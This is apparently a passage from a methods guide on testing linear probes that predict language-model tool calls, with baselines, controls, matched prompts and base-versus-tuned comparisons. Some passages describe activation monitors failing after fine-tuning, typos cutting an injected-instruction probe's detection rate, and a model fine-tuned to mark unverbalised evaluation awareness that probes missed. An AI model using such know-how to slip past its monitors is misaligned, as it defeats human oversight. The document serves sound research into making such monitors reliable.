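In the remaining trials the readout matched neither answer. The researchers set the rule for passing before they ran the test. Part of the rule addresses another simple explanation, that the model and the readout both lean towards tools in a certain part of the list, which would make the readout follow the model's changes of answer without tracking its choice. So they also counted separately the trials in which the model's answer stood later in the list than its answer under the other order. Gemma's readout still matched the answer from the same order more often, by 57 to 31. Gemma passed, but Qwen and Llama did not.

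Qwen's tie may come partly from where the researchers read the activations. At the last layer, its similarities to the ten tools were almost equal, with a median gap of 0.0003 between candidates, compared with 0.063 for Gemma. Repeating the same prompts in the same order changed the readout's pick on 125 of 995 requests. When the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the prompt and read a middle layer just after it, Qwen's counts became 128 against 77, but Llama still failed. They chose this reading after seeing the first results, so it needs a new test.

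A smaller experiment removed the requested tool from the list. In 35 runs across the three models, the model then named another tool from the list. The last-layer activations recorded after the removal identified the replacement in 22 of these runs, while those recorded before the removal identified it in 7. A predictor that used only the request would make the same guess both times. The activations therefore depend on which tools are available, but neither experiment shows whether they reflect a choice of tool or the model's interpretation of the request given the list.

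The same design works for a probe that predicts whether the model calls a tool at all. We reorder the tools or replace one with a similar tool, and keep the requests where the model switches between calling a tool and answering directly. We then count how many of these before-and-after pairs move the probe's score in the right direction. For any predictor that ignores the order of the tools, chance is half of the pairs.

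### Position and earlier calls

When a model works through several steps, the run's history can predict the model's next action without using its activations. A baseline built on this history should use the step number, the number of calls made so far, the name of the last tool, and whether the last message is a tool's output or a new user request. In Tatsat and Shater's company-finance run, predicting a call whenever the last message came from the user would have agreed with their probe on 14 of the 16 steps.

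Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, show how much the assessment of a probe depends on which simple predictor it is compared with. They probed Qwen3-32B for whether one tool call depends on another, using customer-service conversations from tau-bench. They counted call B as depending on call A if at least four consecutive characters of A's output reappear in B's arguments, as when an order lookup uses an ID returned by an earlier user lookup. The data contain 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 runs, and they used each run in turn as the test set.

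| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations with shuffled labels, average of 500 repeats | 0.491 |
| Activations with shuffled labels, best of 500 | 0.565 |
| Position of the two calls and length of the run | 0.792 |
| Position and tool names | 0.823 |
| Position, tool names and text overlap | 0.830 |
| Activations | 0.869 |

The probe beats shuffled labels by 0.38 but the best simple predictor by only 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.06. The smaller margin is the better measure of what can be learned from the activations, though even it may overstate the probe's advantage. The text-overlap predictor used only 36 summary features. Because the labels come from matching text, a predictor that applied the full matching rule would presumably score far above 0.830.

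The researchers also predicted where the advantage over position would disappear, and tested this on indirect dependencies, in which one call feeds another through intermediate calls. Activations added about 0.16 to the positional AUROC on tau-bench's retail conversations and on ToolHop, a benchmark of chained tool use. On TaskBench, where the model writes its whole plan at once and the order of calls almost determines the dependencies, position alone scored 0.891 and adding activations did not improve on that (−0.02). This pattern would be hard to explain if the probe used only position.

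We can also remove position from the activations instead of giving it to a baseline predictor. *Goal-Drift Probes* uses a probe to predict whether an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B will fail at household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. Three steps before the failure, the probe's AUROC was 0.989. Step number could explain this result, since a failing agent often keeps going long after a successful one would have finished. The researchers therefore removed the part of each activation that step number predicts linearly, and the AUROC stayed at 0.939 or higher at every layer.

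To remove the linear effect of step number, we fit a straight line to each coordinate of the activation as a function of step number and keep only the deviations from that line. The deviations have no linear correlation with step number, but they can still depend on it. For example, if a coordinate switches on after step 20, the deviations still jump there, and a probe could use that jump to recognise long runs. Comparing failed and successful runs only at the same step number avoids this problem. This is also simple to do, since it is a within-condition AUROC with step number as the condition.

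Neither method deals with hard tasks, on which failure is likely from the first step. The same activations identified the type of task with 83.4% balanced accuracy, but the probe can't simply have memorised a failure rate for each type, because it reached an average AUROC of 0.99 on types missing from its training data. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found, however, that most early warnings of failure dropped to near chance when they compared repeated attempts at the same task. That comparison would be a more demanding test of this probe.

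### What shuffled labels can and cannot test

Shuffled labels are the most common control in probe studies and the easiest to over-interpret. A probe retrained on shuffled labels should have a held-out AUROC close to 0.5. A score well above that points to an error, such as the same prompt appearing in both the training and test sets. The spread of scores over many shuffles also shows how well the probe could score by chance with so few examples.

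Shuffling the labels does not test whether a probe relies on surface cues, because it also breaks the link between those cues and the tool calls. If the word "search" occurs in 90% of prompts that lead to a call and 10% of those that do not, a "probe" that only checks for that word has an AUROC of 0.90. With shuffled labels, the word is equally common in both classes and the AUROC falls to 0.5, so the word detector passes the control.

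Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a more demanding version to measure how well a probe can memorise. They studied probes that read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence of both the training and the test data. A probe can only get this right by recognising the word and remembering its arbitrary label. They call the accuracy on real labels minus the accuracy on the control task *selectivity*:

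| Probe | Real labels | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the arbitrary one, so its slightly higher accuracy is weak evidence that the activations encode parts of speech in a way the linear probe missed. The first layer of ELMo gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), and the researchers suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. A tool-use probe trained on an early layer may also be relying on word identity.

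A Hewitt–Liang control for tool calls would give each tool a random label. With 40 tools, we label every request for 20 randomly chosen tools "call" and every request for the other 20 "no call", then test the probe on new requests for the same tools. If it scores 0.95, it can recognise tools and memorise a label for each, so its score on the real labels could come from memorising each tool's call rate. We can do the same with request templates or system prompts. Sun and Kazakov describe their control as a Hewitt–Liang control, but they shuffled labels separately for each pair of calls. Nothing the probe memorised in one run could then help in another, so their score of 0.491 tests the procedure and the role of luck more than the probe's capacity to memorise.

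A probe for tool calls can have high selectivity and still only detect a word, because a word detector with one weight has almost no capacity to memorise. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far, for tool calls, in taking high selectivity to mean that a probe succeeds because the activations encode the target property. Low selectivity is also ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task of this kind on a randomly initialised model, and accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods. A score on the control task therefore depends on how easily each word can be read from the activations, as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that giving each word a fixed label removes the ambiguity that makes the real task hard.

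Wu and colleagues tested a linear probe in tau-bench's airline setting, where every tool concerns flights, so the broad topic alone can't identify the next tool. The probe predicted which of five to nine tools came next with 61 to 89% accuracy on five models. Accuracy was 8 to 25% with shuffled training labels and 18 to 42% with random noise in place of the activations. The probe also transferred when the researchers replaced the tools' names with arbitrary tags and then reassigned the tags, so it does not depend on particular names. However, none of these controls tests how well the previous call predicts the next one. An agent normally looks up a reservation before changing or cancelling it, so a table of which tool tends to follow which might predict many of the same calls.

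### The model's own output probabilities

If a model opens its tool calls with a special token, no probe can predict those calls better than that token's probability, though a probe at the last prompt token may match it. Under greedy decoding, the comparison to make is between that probability and the strongest competitor's. A probe becomes useful when the token's probability is unavailable or comes too late, as with reasoning models, calls in the middle of an answer, models with no single opening token, or readings at earlier tokens and layers.

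A probe can beat a simple predictor on other labels. The error probes of Yeats and colleagues mostly did better than the perplexity of the finished call, exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p_t*), where *p_t* is the probability the model gave to the *t*-th of the call's *T* tokens.

The result of Wu and colleagues on wrong choices of tool turned out differently. Their warning signal is the gap between a request's similarities to the two closest tool vectors. They compared its AUROC for predicting errors on BFCL with those of several rivals:

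| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two closest tool vectors | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whether two or more tools on the list have example requests | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Gap, only on lists with two or more such tools | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Sentence encoder's gap, on the same lists | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Log-probability margin between full tool names | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
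| Number of errors | 19 | 15 | 10 |

The second row uses no model. Some tools in BFCL have no other example request, so the researchers built those tools' vectors from their descriptions. When only one tool on a list had example requests, its vector stood out, and the median gap was about four times as wide as on other lists. The three models also made only 1 error in 701 calls on these lists. The gap could therefore predict errors just by reflecting how the researchers built the vectors. Within the lists where errors do occur, the gap's score fell to between 0.51 and 0.63, below the sentence encoder's score on every model. All of these numbers are imprecise because there were only 10 to 19 errors per model.

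The best predictor was the model's own output. This method scores the full name of each candidate tool and compares the two most probable names. It takes more than twice as long as processing the prompt, while computing the gap takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the gap could still be the practical choice if it worked. MetaTool is a cleaner test because every candidate tool has example requests and each model makes more than 250 errors. On MetaTool, the gap scored 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.53 for Qwen 3 4B and 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B. A gap computed only from the text of requests and tool descriptions scored 0.73 to 0.74 for all three.

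We should measure a simple predictor where it has a chance to work, because beating a weak one can make a signal look good. On BFCL, the gap easily beat the probability margin at the first output token, which scored only 0.56 to 0.62. But the models rarely began their answers with the tool's name, so this margin usually compared the probabilities of tool names when the model was about to write something else. On MetaTool, the prompt opened the answer so that the tool's name came next, and the same margin scored 0.70 to 0.80.

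### Matching the wording

We can also write prompts in which a cue can't predict the label, instead of measuring how well it does. Kwon (2026) did this in *They Infer What You Meant* for a different kind of intention, whether a person sharing something they made wants recognition or criticism. Kwon used one message per purpose for each of 60 objects, 120 in total. Both messages about an object end with the same text, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." An opening sentence sets the purpose by expressing pride or asking for blunt comments, and each purpose has eight openings with different vocabulary.

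The probe was trained on seven pairs of openings and tested on the eighth. A bag-of-words classifier had an accuracy of 0.48 on the same split, so the words in the other seven pairs did not help classify the eighth. The probe on Qwen2.5-3B reached 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. For comparison, Kwon deliberately built a flawed version with distinctive wording in each class and no held-out openings, on which the probe scored 1.00 at every layer. A perfect score from the earliest layers is a warning sign, and it disappeared when the wording was matched across classes.

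The requests for criticism contain an instruction and the expressions of pride do not, so the probe might only have detected the presence of a request. In another version, one kind of sender asks for celebration and the other asks for criticism. Bag-of-words accuracy rose to 0.69, because people use different words for the two requests, while the probe scored about 0.9 to 1.00 on four models.

Kwon's probe is meant to detect what the sender means, whereas a tool-call probe is meant to predict what the model will do. A tool-call probe could score well just by detecting what the user means, and this design does not rule that out, because a sentence encoder would probably transfer between the openings too. In Kwon's behavioural results, Qwen2.5-3B offered feedback to 35% of the senders who only wanted recognition, even though the probe identified what all of them wanted. A tool-call probe could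 likewise detect perfectly that a user wants a search and still fail to predict that the model will not run one.

### A recipe for matched prompts about tool calls

A good test set for tool calls has to include prompts that talk about tools but don't lead to a call, and prompts that lead to a call without mentioning one. Four requests show the idea, all under the same system prompt and with the same search tool available:

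| Request | Mentions the tool | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Search for today's ferry times to Skye. | Yes | Call |
| Have the ferry times to Skye changed today? | No | Call |
| What does the search tool return when nothing matches? | Yes | No call |
| Turn "the ferry leaves at nine" into a question. | No | No call |

Gong and colleagues provide prompts for the less obvious rows. They wrote 600 requests without an instruction, such as questions that begin "Is it true that" and remarks that the user has not got round to something yet. Some of these led Qwen3-8B to call a tool. In their coding prompts, the task with no verb led to a call 32.3% of the time, so such prompts supply examples of both calls and non-calls without a verb for the probe to detect. Unrelated questions under the full set of tool instructions led to no calls, which makes them better negative examples than ordinary chats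 without tools.

The steps are as follows:

1. Write families of requests like the one above, with varied subjects and wording. Add pairs in which the request stays the same and the tool list changes, so that the right tool is present in one version and only a similar one in the other.
2. Run the model several times on every prompt and label it by what the model did. Some prompts will not behave as expected, and we should keep them, because filtering them out, as Gong and colleagues did, can make the wording a perfect predictor.
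3. Select equal numbers of prompts from the four combinations of mention and call. Mentioning the tool then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Balance prompt length in the same way.
4. Keep each family in one fold, and hold out wordings as well as subjects.
5. Run the bag of words, the sentence encoder and the condition predictor on the finished set. If one of them scores well above 0.5, find the cue it uses and write prompts that break it.
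6. Report the probe's AUROC on the balanced set, and separately its AUROC for calls without a mention against mentions without a call.

The last comparison is the hardest, because a probe that relies on mentions gets it backwards. Suppose that a coming call raises a probe's score by 2, a mention of the tool raises it by 1.5, and the scores otherwise vary normally with a standard deviation of 1. Its AUROC then depends heavily on which prompts we compare:

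| Comparison | Difference in mean score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with a mention against non-calls without one | 3.5 | 0.99 |
| Calls against non-calls, both with a mention | 2 | 0.92 |
| Calls without a mention against non-calls with one | 0.5 | 0.64 |

Ordinary datasets consist mostly of the first comparison. A probe that detected only mentions would score 0.86 on that comparison, 0.5 on the second and 0.14 on the third.

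The set should also contain edits that don't change the model's behaviour. *Latent Undertow* found that a typo that didn't change a model's response still rotated the direction a probe reads by 43 to 56 degrees at the affected token, though the effect mostly faded within about ten tokens. About three typos per message cut the detection rate of a probe for injected instructions by 12 percentage points, at a threshold with 1% false alarms. For tool calls, we can add typos, change punctuation or replace a city's name, run the model again, and keep the pairs in which the call rate stays the same. If these edits change the probe's score as much as a real switch between calling and answering does, the probe is responding to changes in the text that don't affect the model's choice.

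## Comparing the instruction-tuned model with its base model

Matched prompts can remove a cue only if we can write tool prompts without it. Some cues appear in nearly every tool prompt because instruction tuning used prompts that contain them. The base model has the same architecture and pretraining but no instruction tuning, so comparing the two models can help show how much a probe depends on that tuning.

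### Patterns that instruction tuning teaches

Function-calling training examples often share stock phrases, such as a sentence that lists the available functions, in addition to the chat markers, JSON tool lists and frequent calls already described. Both the model and a probe can learn any of these patterns.

*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) gives an extreme example. It measured how likely a 600-million-parameter model was to open its turn with a tool call at each of 15 training checkpoints. The probability was 0.86 after 1,000 training steps and above 0.999 from step 30,000. One test prompt explicitly told the model not to call a tool, but the call-opening token was about as likely there as on the other prompts, and the model made a call at every checkpoint. A probe that only recognises the format would therefore predict this model's calls, but it would fail on a model that has learned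 when to refrain.

### Four versions of the comparison

We can compare the two models in four ways:

| Probe fitted to | Applied to | Calls to predict | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base activations, tuned model's calls | Base model | Tuned model's | Pretraining already makes a useful cue easy to read |
| Tuned activations, tuned model's calls | Base model, unchanged | Tuned model's | The tuned probe's direction reads the same cue in the base model |
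| Base activations, tuned model's calls | Tuned model, unchanged | Tuned model's | The base probe's direction still works after instruction tuning |
| Base activations, base model's calls | Base model | Base model's | The base model's own calls are predictable |

In the first version, the labels come from the tuned model's behaviour, so the base model acts as a capable text encoder. Its own tendency to call tools matters only if it resembles the tuned model's. We should choose the layer and penalty separately for each model, because the best layer may differ. In the two transfer versions, we keep the probe's layer, weights and standardisation unchanged.

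The last version requires a base model that sometimes calls a tool and sometimes answers directly. A few worked examples in the prompt can help, if half show tool calls and half show direct answers. The tuned model's prompt must then include the same examples.

### Keeping the text identical

If the tuned model gets a chat prompt and the base model gets plain text, a difference between their probes may come from the prompt format rather than from instruction tuning. Using the chat template for both avoids this, but the base model may rarely have seen the template's control tokens, so their embeddings may be poorly trained.

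Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gave every model the raw request, with no chat template or start token, so related models, which shared a tokeniser, received exactly the same tokens. Wu and colleagues used a common bare prompt for one of their comparisons. It contained the tool list, the request, the word "Answer" and the opening of a JSON call. Their template also contained an accidental doubled brace, and anyone reproducing their activations has to keep it.

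A prompt that already opens a tool call works for studying which tool the model names, but it removes the choice of whether to call one. A probe for that choice needs a prompt that stops before the call begins. The tuned model may also behave differently outside its chat format, so we have to collect its calls again with the plain prompt.

The best comparison runs both models in both formats and labels each prompt by the tuned model's call in that format. If the tuned model's advantage appears only with the chat template, the template is probably responsible. The reading position may also matter. A base model hasn't learned to treat the assistant marker as the start of an answer, so the information may be at earlier tokens. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens, which reduces the dependence on any one of them.

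### How well probes transfer

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to separate safe from unsafe requests. The prompts came from XSTest, in which both the safe and unsafe requests contain alarming words, as in a question about how to "kill" a Python process. The probes' AUROC on held-out prompt types was 0.88 to 0.93. The AUROC changed by only −0.006 to +0.027 on the models' instruction-tuned versions.

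Yet instruction tuning had rotated the difference of means by 17 to 34 degrees. By the same rough estimate as for Wang and colleagues' domain directions, rotating a probe by 30 degrees would lower its AUROC only from 0.95 to 0.92. Changes in the activations perpendicular to the probe's weights don't affect its score, so measuring the angle is a poor substitute for testing the probe.

Truthfulness probes also transferred well in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025). On four datasets, probes trained on the Mistral-7B base model were about as accurate on the instruction-tuned model's activations as the tuned model's own probes, or more accurate, with differences ranging from 0.2 points lower to 4.7 points higher. In both studies, the labels describe the text, so they are the same for every model. Good transfer shows that a cue the probes can read is still present after instruction tuning,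 but a tool-call probe has to predict behaviour that instruction tuning may have changed completely.

### Base models that identify a tool but rarely name it

On BFCL, Wu and colleagues compared the tool each model wrote with the tool their readout picked from its activations:

| | Model wrote the right tool | Activations identified the right tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B base | 2% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 4B base | 3% | 75% |
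| Gemma 3 12B base | 5% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 10% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B tuned | 92% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B tuned | 95% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B tuned | 90% | 53% |

In an earlier abstract, Wu and colleagues gave ranges of 69 to 82% for reading and 2 to 10% for writing. They suggested that pretraining forms the representation and instruction tuning later connects it to the output. In the later version, they leave open which stage of training builds the mechanism.

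For Gemma 3 4B, the rate of correct calls is 89 percentage points higher in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model, but the readout's accuracy is almost the same. If the readout measured the model's disposition to write a particular tool's name, its accuracy should have changed much more. It probably reflects which tool the request calls for, which a sentence encoder could also identify from the request alone.

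Comparing the two columns exaggerates how much information about the right tool is in the base models' activations but missing from their output. The readout only has to choose among the listed tools, about four per request, and would be right about 29% of the time by guessing, whereas a model writing freely can produce any text. Wu and colleagues also ranked the candidate tools by the scores that Gemma 3 4B base's final layer gave to the first token of each name. The right tool came first on 49% of requests, close to the 53% for the activation readout at that layer. The base model's output scores therefore contain a fair amount of information about the right tool, even though the model rarely writes the tool's name.

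Not knowing how to start a JSON call doesn't explain the Gemma 3 base models' poor results. When the researchers added the opening of the JSON to the prompt, so that the model only had to continue with the function's name, accuracy on 150 requests fell from 3.3% to 2.0% for Gemma 3 1B base and from 2.0% to 1.3% for Gemma 3 4B base. Qwen 3 4B base was right on 58% of requests without the JSON opening and 80% with it, so the gap isn't a general property of base models. Qwen's pretraining data may have included function-calling text, in which case its base model doesn't show how a model behaves before any tool training.

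### Exchanging directions between Gemma models

Wu and colleagues also used the average activations from one version of Gemma 3 4B to read the other version's activations. Both models received the same bare prompt, and guessing would be right 20% of the time:

| Layer | Base, own averages | Base, tuned model's averages | Tuned, own averages | Tuned, base model's averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 55% | 68% | 53% |
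| 22 | 55% | 51% | 62% | 52% |
| 33 (last) | 57% | 31% | 55% | 52% |

At the two middle layers, swapping the averages between models kept 78 to 93% of the accuracy that each model had with its own averages. Transfer was much weaker when each model used its own prompt template. A failed transfer between a chat prompt and a plain prompt is therefore weak evidence that instruction tuning created a new representation.

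The Gemma 3 4B result also doesn't hold for every model. With exchanged averages, accuracy was 62 to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B but only 22 to 38% for Gemma 3 12B. At the last layer of Gemma 3 4B, transfer worked much better from base to tuned than from tuned to base. The tuned averages there may contain more information about the tuned model's upcoming output. Wu and colleagues found that the directions between tools were 1.5 to 1.9 times as aligned with the output weights for the tool's name in the tuned models as in the base models.

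### Interpreting equal and unequal scores

Suppose a call probe has an AUROC of 0.94 on the tuned model, and a new probe on the base model's activations predicts the tuned model's calls with an AUROC of 0.93. Almost all the information the probe needs was then already readable after pretraining. That information could be the topic of the request, which would make the tuned probe a topic detector. But instruction tuning could also have taught the model to base its calls on a feature learned in pretraining. The probe would then detect a real cause of the tuned model's behaviour, even though the base model has the same feature and makes no calls.

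If the tuned model's probe scores 0.94 and the base model's probe scores 0.80, the difference could come from a learned disposition or from learned format recognition. We can test this by repeating the comparison among prompts with the same markers, tool layout and system instruction. If the scores become 0.82 for the tuned model and 0.80 for the base model, most of the difference came from format. If they stay near 0.94 and 0.80, something other than format is easier to decode from the tuned model. This could be its disposition or a better interpretation of the request.

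More tool training doesn't necessarily improve a probe. Yeats and colleagues found that probes for errors in finished calls had an AUROC about 0.05 higher on general instruction-tuned models than on models tuned specifically for tools. The difference was in the same direction for two models tuned from the same Llama 3.1 8B base. But each probe predicted its own model's errors, and the errors that remain after tool training may be harder to detect. When comparing a tuned model with its base, using the tuned model's calls as labels for both probes avoids this problem.

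When a probe fails only after transfer, the cue may still be present along a different direction. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, learned a linear map from one model's activations to another's by running the same unlabelled prompts through both. When the map's training data included prompts like those the directions were meant for, directions for sentiment and for correct answers on TruthfulQA kept 93 to 101% of the effect of the target model's own directions when transferred between base and instruction-tuned models. On ARC, a set of science questions, the figure was 61 to 92%.

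The choice of prompts for the map matters because the map can't learn about directions along which its training activations don't vary. Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score. If *X* contains the source model's centred activations, λ is the ridge penalty and δ is the source's difference of means, written as a row vector, the score is

*c* = ‖δ*S*‖ / ‖δ‖, where *S* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*X*

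*S* multiplies δ by *s*²/(*s*² + λ) along a principal component whose squared activations sum to *s*². The parts of δ along components with little variation almost disappear, and *c* falls towards 0. Between instruction-tuned models, a map trained on ordinary questions, including 600 from ARC, achieved only 16% of the native improvement on ARC. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, but the map was trained only on questions. The training data for a map used with tool-call probes should include complete prompts with tool lists, with both requests that lead to calls and requests that don't.

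### Untrained networks as a control

Unlike a base model, which has already learned a great deal about language, a network with the same architecture and random weights has learned nothing. A probe can still score above chance on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe trained on a randomly initialised BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy. The paper recommends using such networks as a null model, a comparison in which we know the mechanism of interest is absent.

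Models with random weights still preserve some differences between tokens. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for coordinates that separate categories of tokens in three models. The average score was 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights and 0.76 to 0.84 after training. The paper attributes the untrained models' excess over 0.5 to similarities between token embeddings that survive the random layers.

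A probe's score on an untrained model can be a large share of its score on the trained one. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a probe for memorised text had an average effect of 0.188 on an untrained Pythia-70M and 0.323 on the pretrained model. The two models differed more in where the effect appeared, which an average over layers would not show. The pretrained model reached 0.643 at its fourth layer.

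We can train a probe to predict the tuned model's tool-call labels from the activations of several randomly initialised copies. If AUROC is 0.72 on the random networks, 0.90 on the base model and 0.94 on the tuned model, word identity and architecture account for much of the result, and pretraining adds more than instruction tuning does. We can't tell from these differences whether the tuned model uses the information the probe detects.

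### Prompts on which two models disagree

A stricter test uses prompts on which one model calls a tool and the other answers directly. If each probe detects its own model's disposition to call a tool, it should predict whether that model calls one.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran this test on whether a model will answer a question correctly. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they trained one probe on its own activations and others on the other models' activations, all to predict whether the first model answered correctly. Across all questions, probes trained on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. The models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that detected whether Llama would succeed usually also predicted whether Qwen would.

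The researchers then scored the probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a retrained probe could predict one model's outcome by reversing a signal about the other's. On factual questions, but not on mathematics, each model's own probe now did better than the probes on its peers. When the comparison also included the larger Qwen3-32B, the average advantage on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC for the three original models. The advantage appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew with depth.

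These gaps are small, and part of them may come from a disadvantage of the probe trained on Llama's activations. If those activations contain information specific to Llama, a probe that uses it to predict Qwen's behaviour will be wrong on exactly the questions where the two models disagree. Qwen's own probe could therefore do better without using any information specific to Qwen. The comparison should also include a sentence encoder trained on Qwen's labels, because it has no such information about Llama.

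Other studies find clearer differences between models. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), a probe for important reasoning steps trained on GPT-OSS had 78% accuracy on that model. Probes trained on four other models reached only 54 to 62% on GPT-OSS's activations after the researchers aligned them. The models may encode importance differently, or the alignment may have been poor, as Armstrong and colleagues' results on coverage suggest.

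The closest result for tools is Wu and colleagues' comparison of wrong tool choices, in which only Gemma's activations clearly predicted its own errors better than another model's did. That test concerns which tool a model names. For the choice between calling and answering, we could proceed as follows:

1. Run two models on the same prompts with the same tools, and label each prompt by each model's call.
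2. For each model's calls, fit one probe to its own activations, one to the other model's activations and one to sentence-encoder vectors.
3. Train on all the training prompts, including those on which the models agree.
4. On held-out prompts where they disagree, compare the three AUROCs for each model.

On these prompts, one model calls a tool exactly when the other doesn't, so a single score computed from the text can't predict the calls of both models. If its AUROC is 0.70 for the first model, it is 0.30 for the second. Text classifiers fitted separately to each model can do better, because one model may call mainly for arithmetic and the other for obscure facts. The sentence encoder therefore needs its own fit for each model.

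The test also needs some questions where only the first model calls a tool and some where only the second does. On Chen and colleagues' questions, one Qwen3 model called a tool 7% of the time and another 83%. They must have disagreed on at least 76% of the questions, but the model with the lower rate can have been the only one to call on at most 7%, so there may be too few such cases, or none, to calculate a useful AUROC. Two models with similar call rates are a better choice. A base model that almost never calls a tool has the same problem, but Qwen 3 4B base might be usable with a suitable prompt.

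Even with balanced disagreements, the test needs many prompts. Suppose the models disagree on 200 prompts, and each model is the only one to call a tool on 100 of them. The AUROC of a probe that guesses at random would have a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than the advantages Ashuach and colleagues found on TriviaQA. In their work, 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, another factual dataset, produced 1,592 disagreements between two models. With 1,600 balanced disagreements, the standard error would be about 0.014.

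### Probe drift after further fine-tuning

Operators often fine-tune a model again after someone has trained a probe on it. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests whether the old probe still works. Duan trained probes on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that call for a refusal. Duan then kept the probes fixed while the models changed.

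Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with less precision, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1 to 3% of tests, depending on the method. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights, caused a loss that large in 43% of tests. QLoRA, which combines LoRA with a quantised model, did so in 54%. Merging the LoRA additions into the model's weights made almost no difference, so the loss came from the change in weights and not from the way the software applied it.

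How much the probes degraded depended heavily on what they detected. Across all updates, 57% of tests of the personal-information probes showed a large loss, compared with 8% of tests of the refusal probes. The refusal probes used XSTest, the dataset on which Tsatsos found that probes still worked after instruction tuning. The two studies' results therefore agree where they overlap, but the good transfer on XSTest may not extend to tool calls.

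Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there but along a different direction. In a smaller test, realigning the new activations with the old ones, without any labels, repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. But Duan's labels describe the prompts, so they don't change when the model does. Fine-tuning can change which prompts lead a model to call tools, and a realigned tool-call probe might then predict what the old model would have done rather than what the updated model does. Checking for this requires fresh call labels from the updated model.

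In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its response when it recognised a prompt as an evaluation. They built ten linear probes for evaluation awareness on the original model, then applied them to the fine-tuned model before it wrote the sign. None predicted the sign reliably. Fine-tuning may have changed the relevant direction, or the probes may never have detected what leads the fine-tuned model to write the sign. Training a new probe on the sign would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers deliberately built their probes without information about what the sign meant.

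We can also run a disagreement test between versions of a model from before and after an update. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model start calling a tool on 40 prompts and stop on 60 others. We calculate how much the old probe's score changed on each prompt, then the AUROC of that change for separating the 40 from the 60. A shift that affects every score equally doesn't alter this AUROC, and neither does a cue that contributes the same amount before and after the update. A value well above 0.5 means the probe's score follows the change in behaviour. If the value is near 0.5 but a retrained probe predicts the new calls well, either the direction has moved or the old probe was detecting a cue that no longer influences the new model's calls.

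## Changing the activation along the direction

To test whether a model uses the signal a probe detects, we change the activation along the probe's direction while the model runs and see whether its tool calls change. Comparing models can't test this, though it can show when the signal becomes readable.

### Four interventions

Let *v* be a direction, such as a difference of means, and *v̂* = *v*/‖*v*‖ the same direction scaled to length 1. The projection *h*·*v̂* is an activation's position along it. Each intervention changes this position and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

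| Intervention | New activation | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Adding (steering) | *h* + α*v* | Moving activations this way is enough to change calls |
| Clamping | *h* + (*c* − *h*·*v̂*)*v̂* | The call rate depends on the position, even when every prompt has the same one |
| Removing | *h* − (*h*·*v̂*)*v̂* | Calls depend on the component that the edit deletes |
| Patching | *h* + ((*h*′ − *h*)·*v̂*)*v̂* | The difference along *v* between two real prompts explains part of the difference in their calls |

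Here *c* is a value we choose and *h*′ is the activation from another prompt. Removing is the same as clamping to *c* = 0.

Suppose one prompt has a projection of −3 and leads to a direct answer, and another has a projection of −1 and leads to a tool call. Adding 2 units moves them to −1 and 1. Clamping both to −2 removes the difference between them but keeps their average. Removing the component moves both to 0, which is higher than either original value. Patching the second prompt's value into the first moves the first prompt's projection from −3 to −1.

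Adding α*v* supports the weakest claim, because it can push activations to values that no prompt produces. If *v* is a difference of means, α = 1 moves the average no-call activation to the average call activation, and a much larger α moves it outside the normal range. Patching only uses values along *v* that occur in real prompts. All four methods need a control with an unrelated direction, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model.

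### Steering two reasoning models

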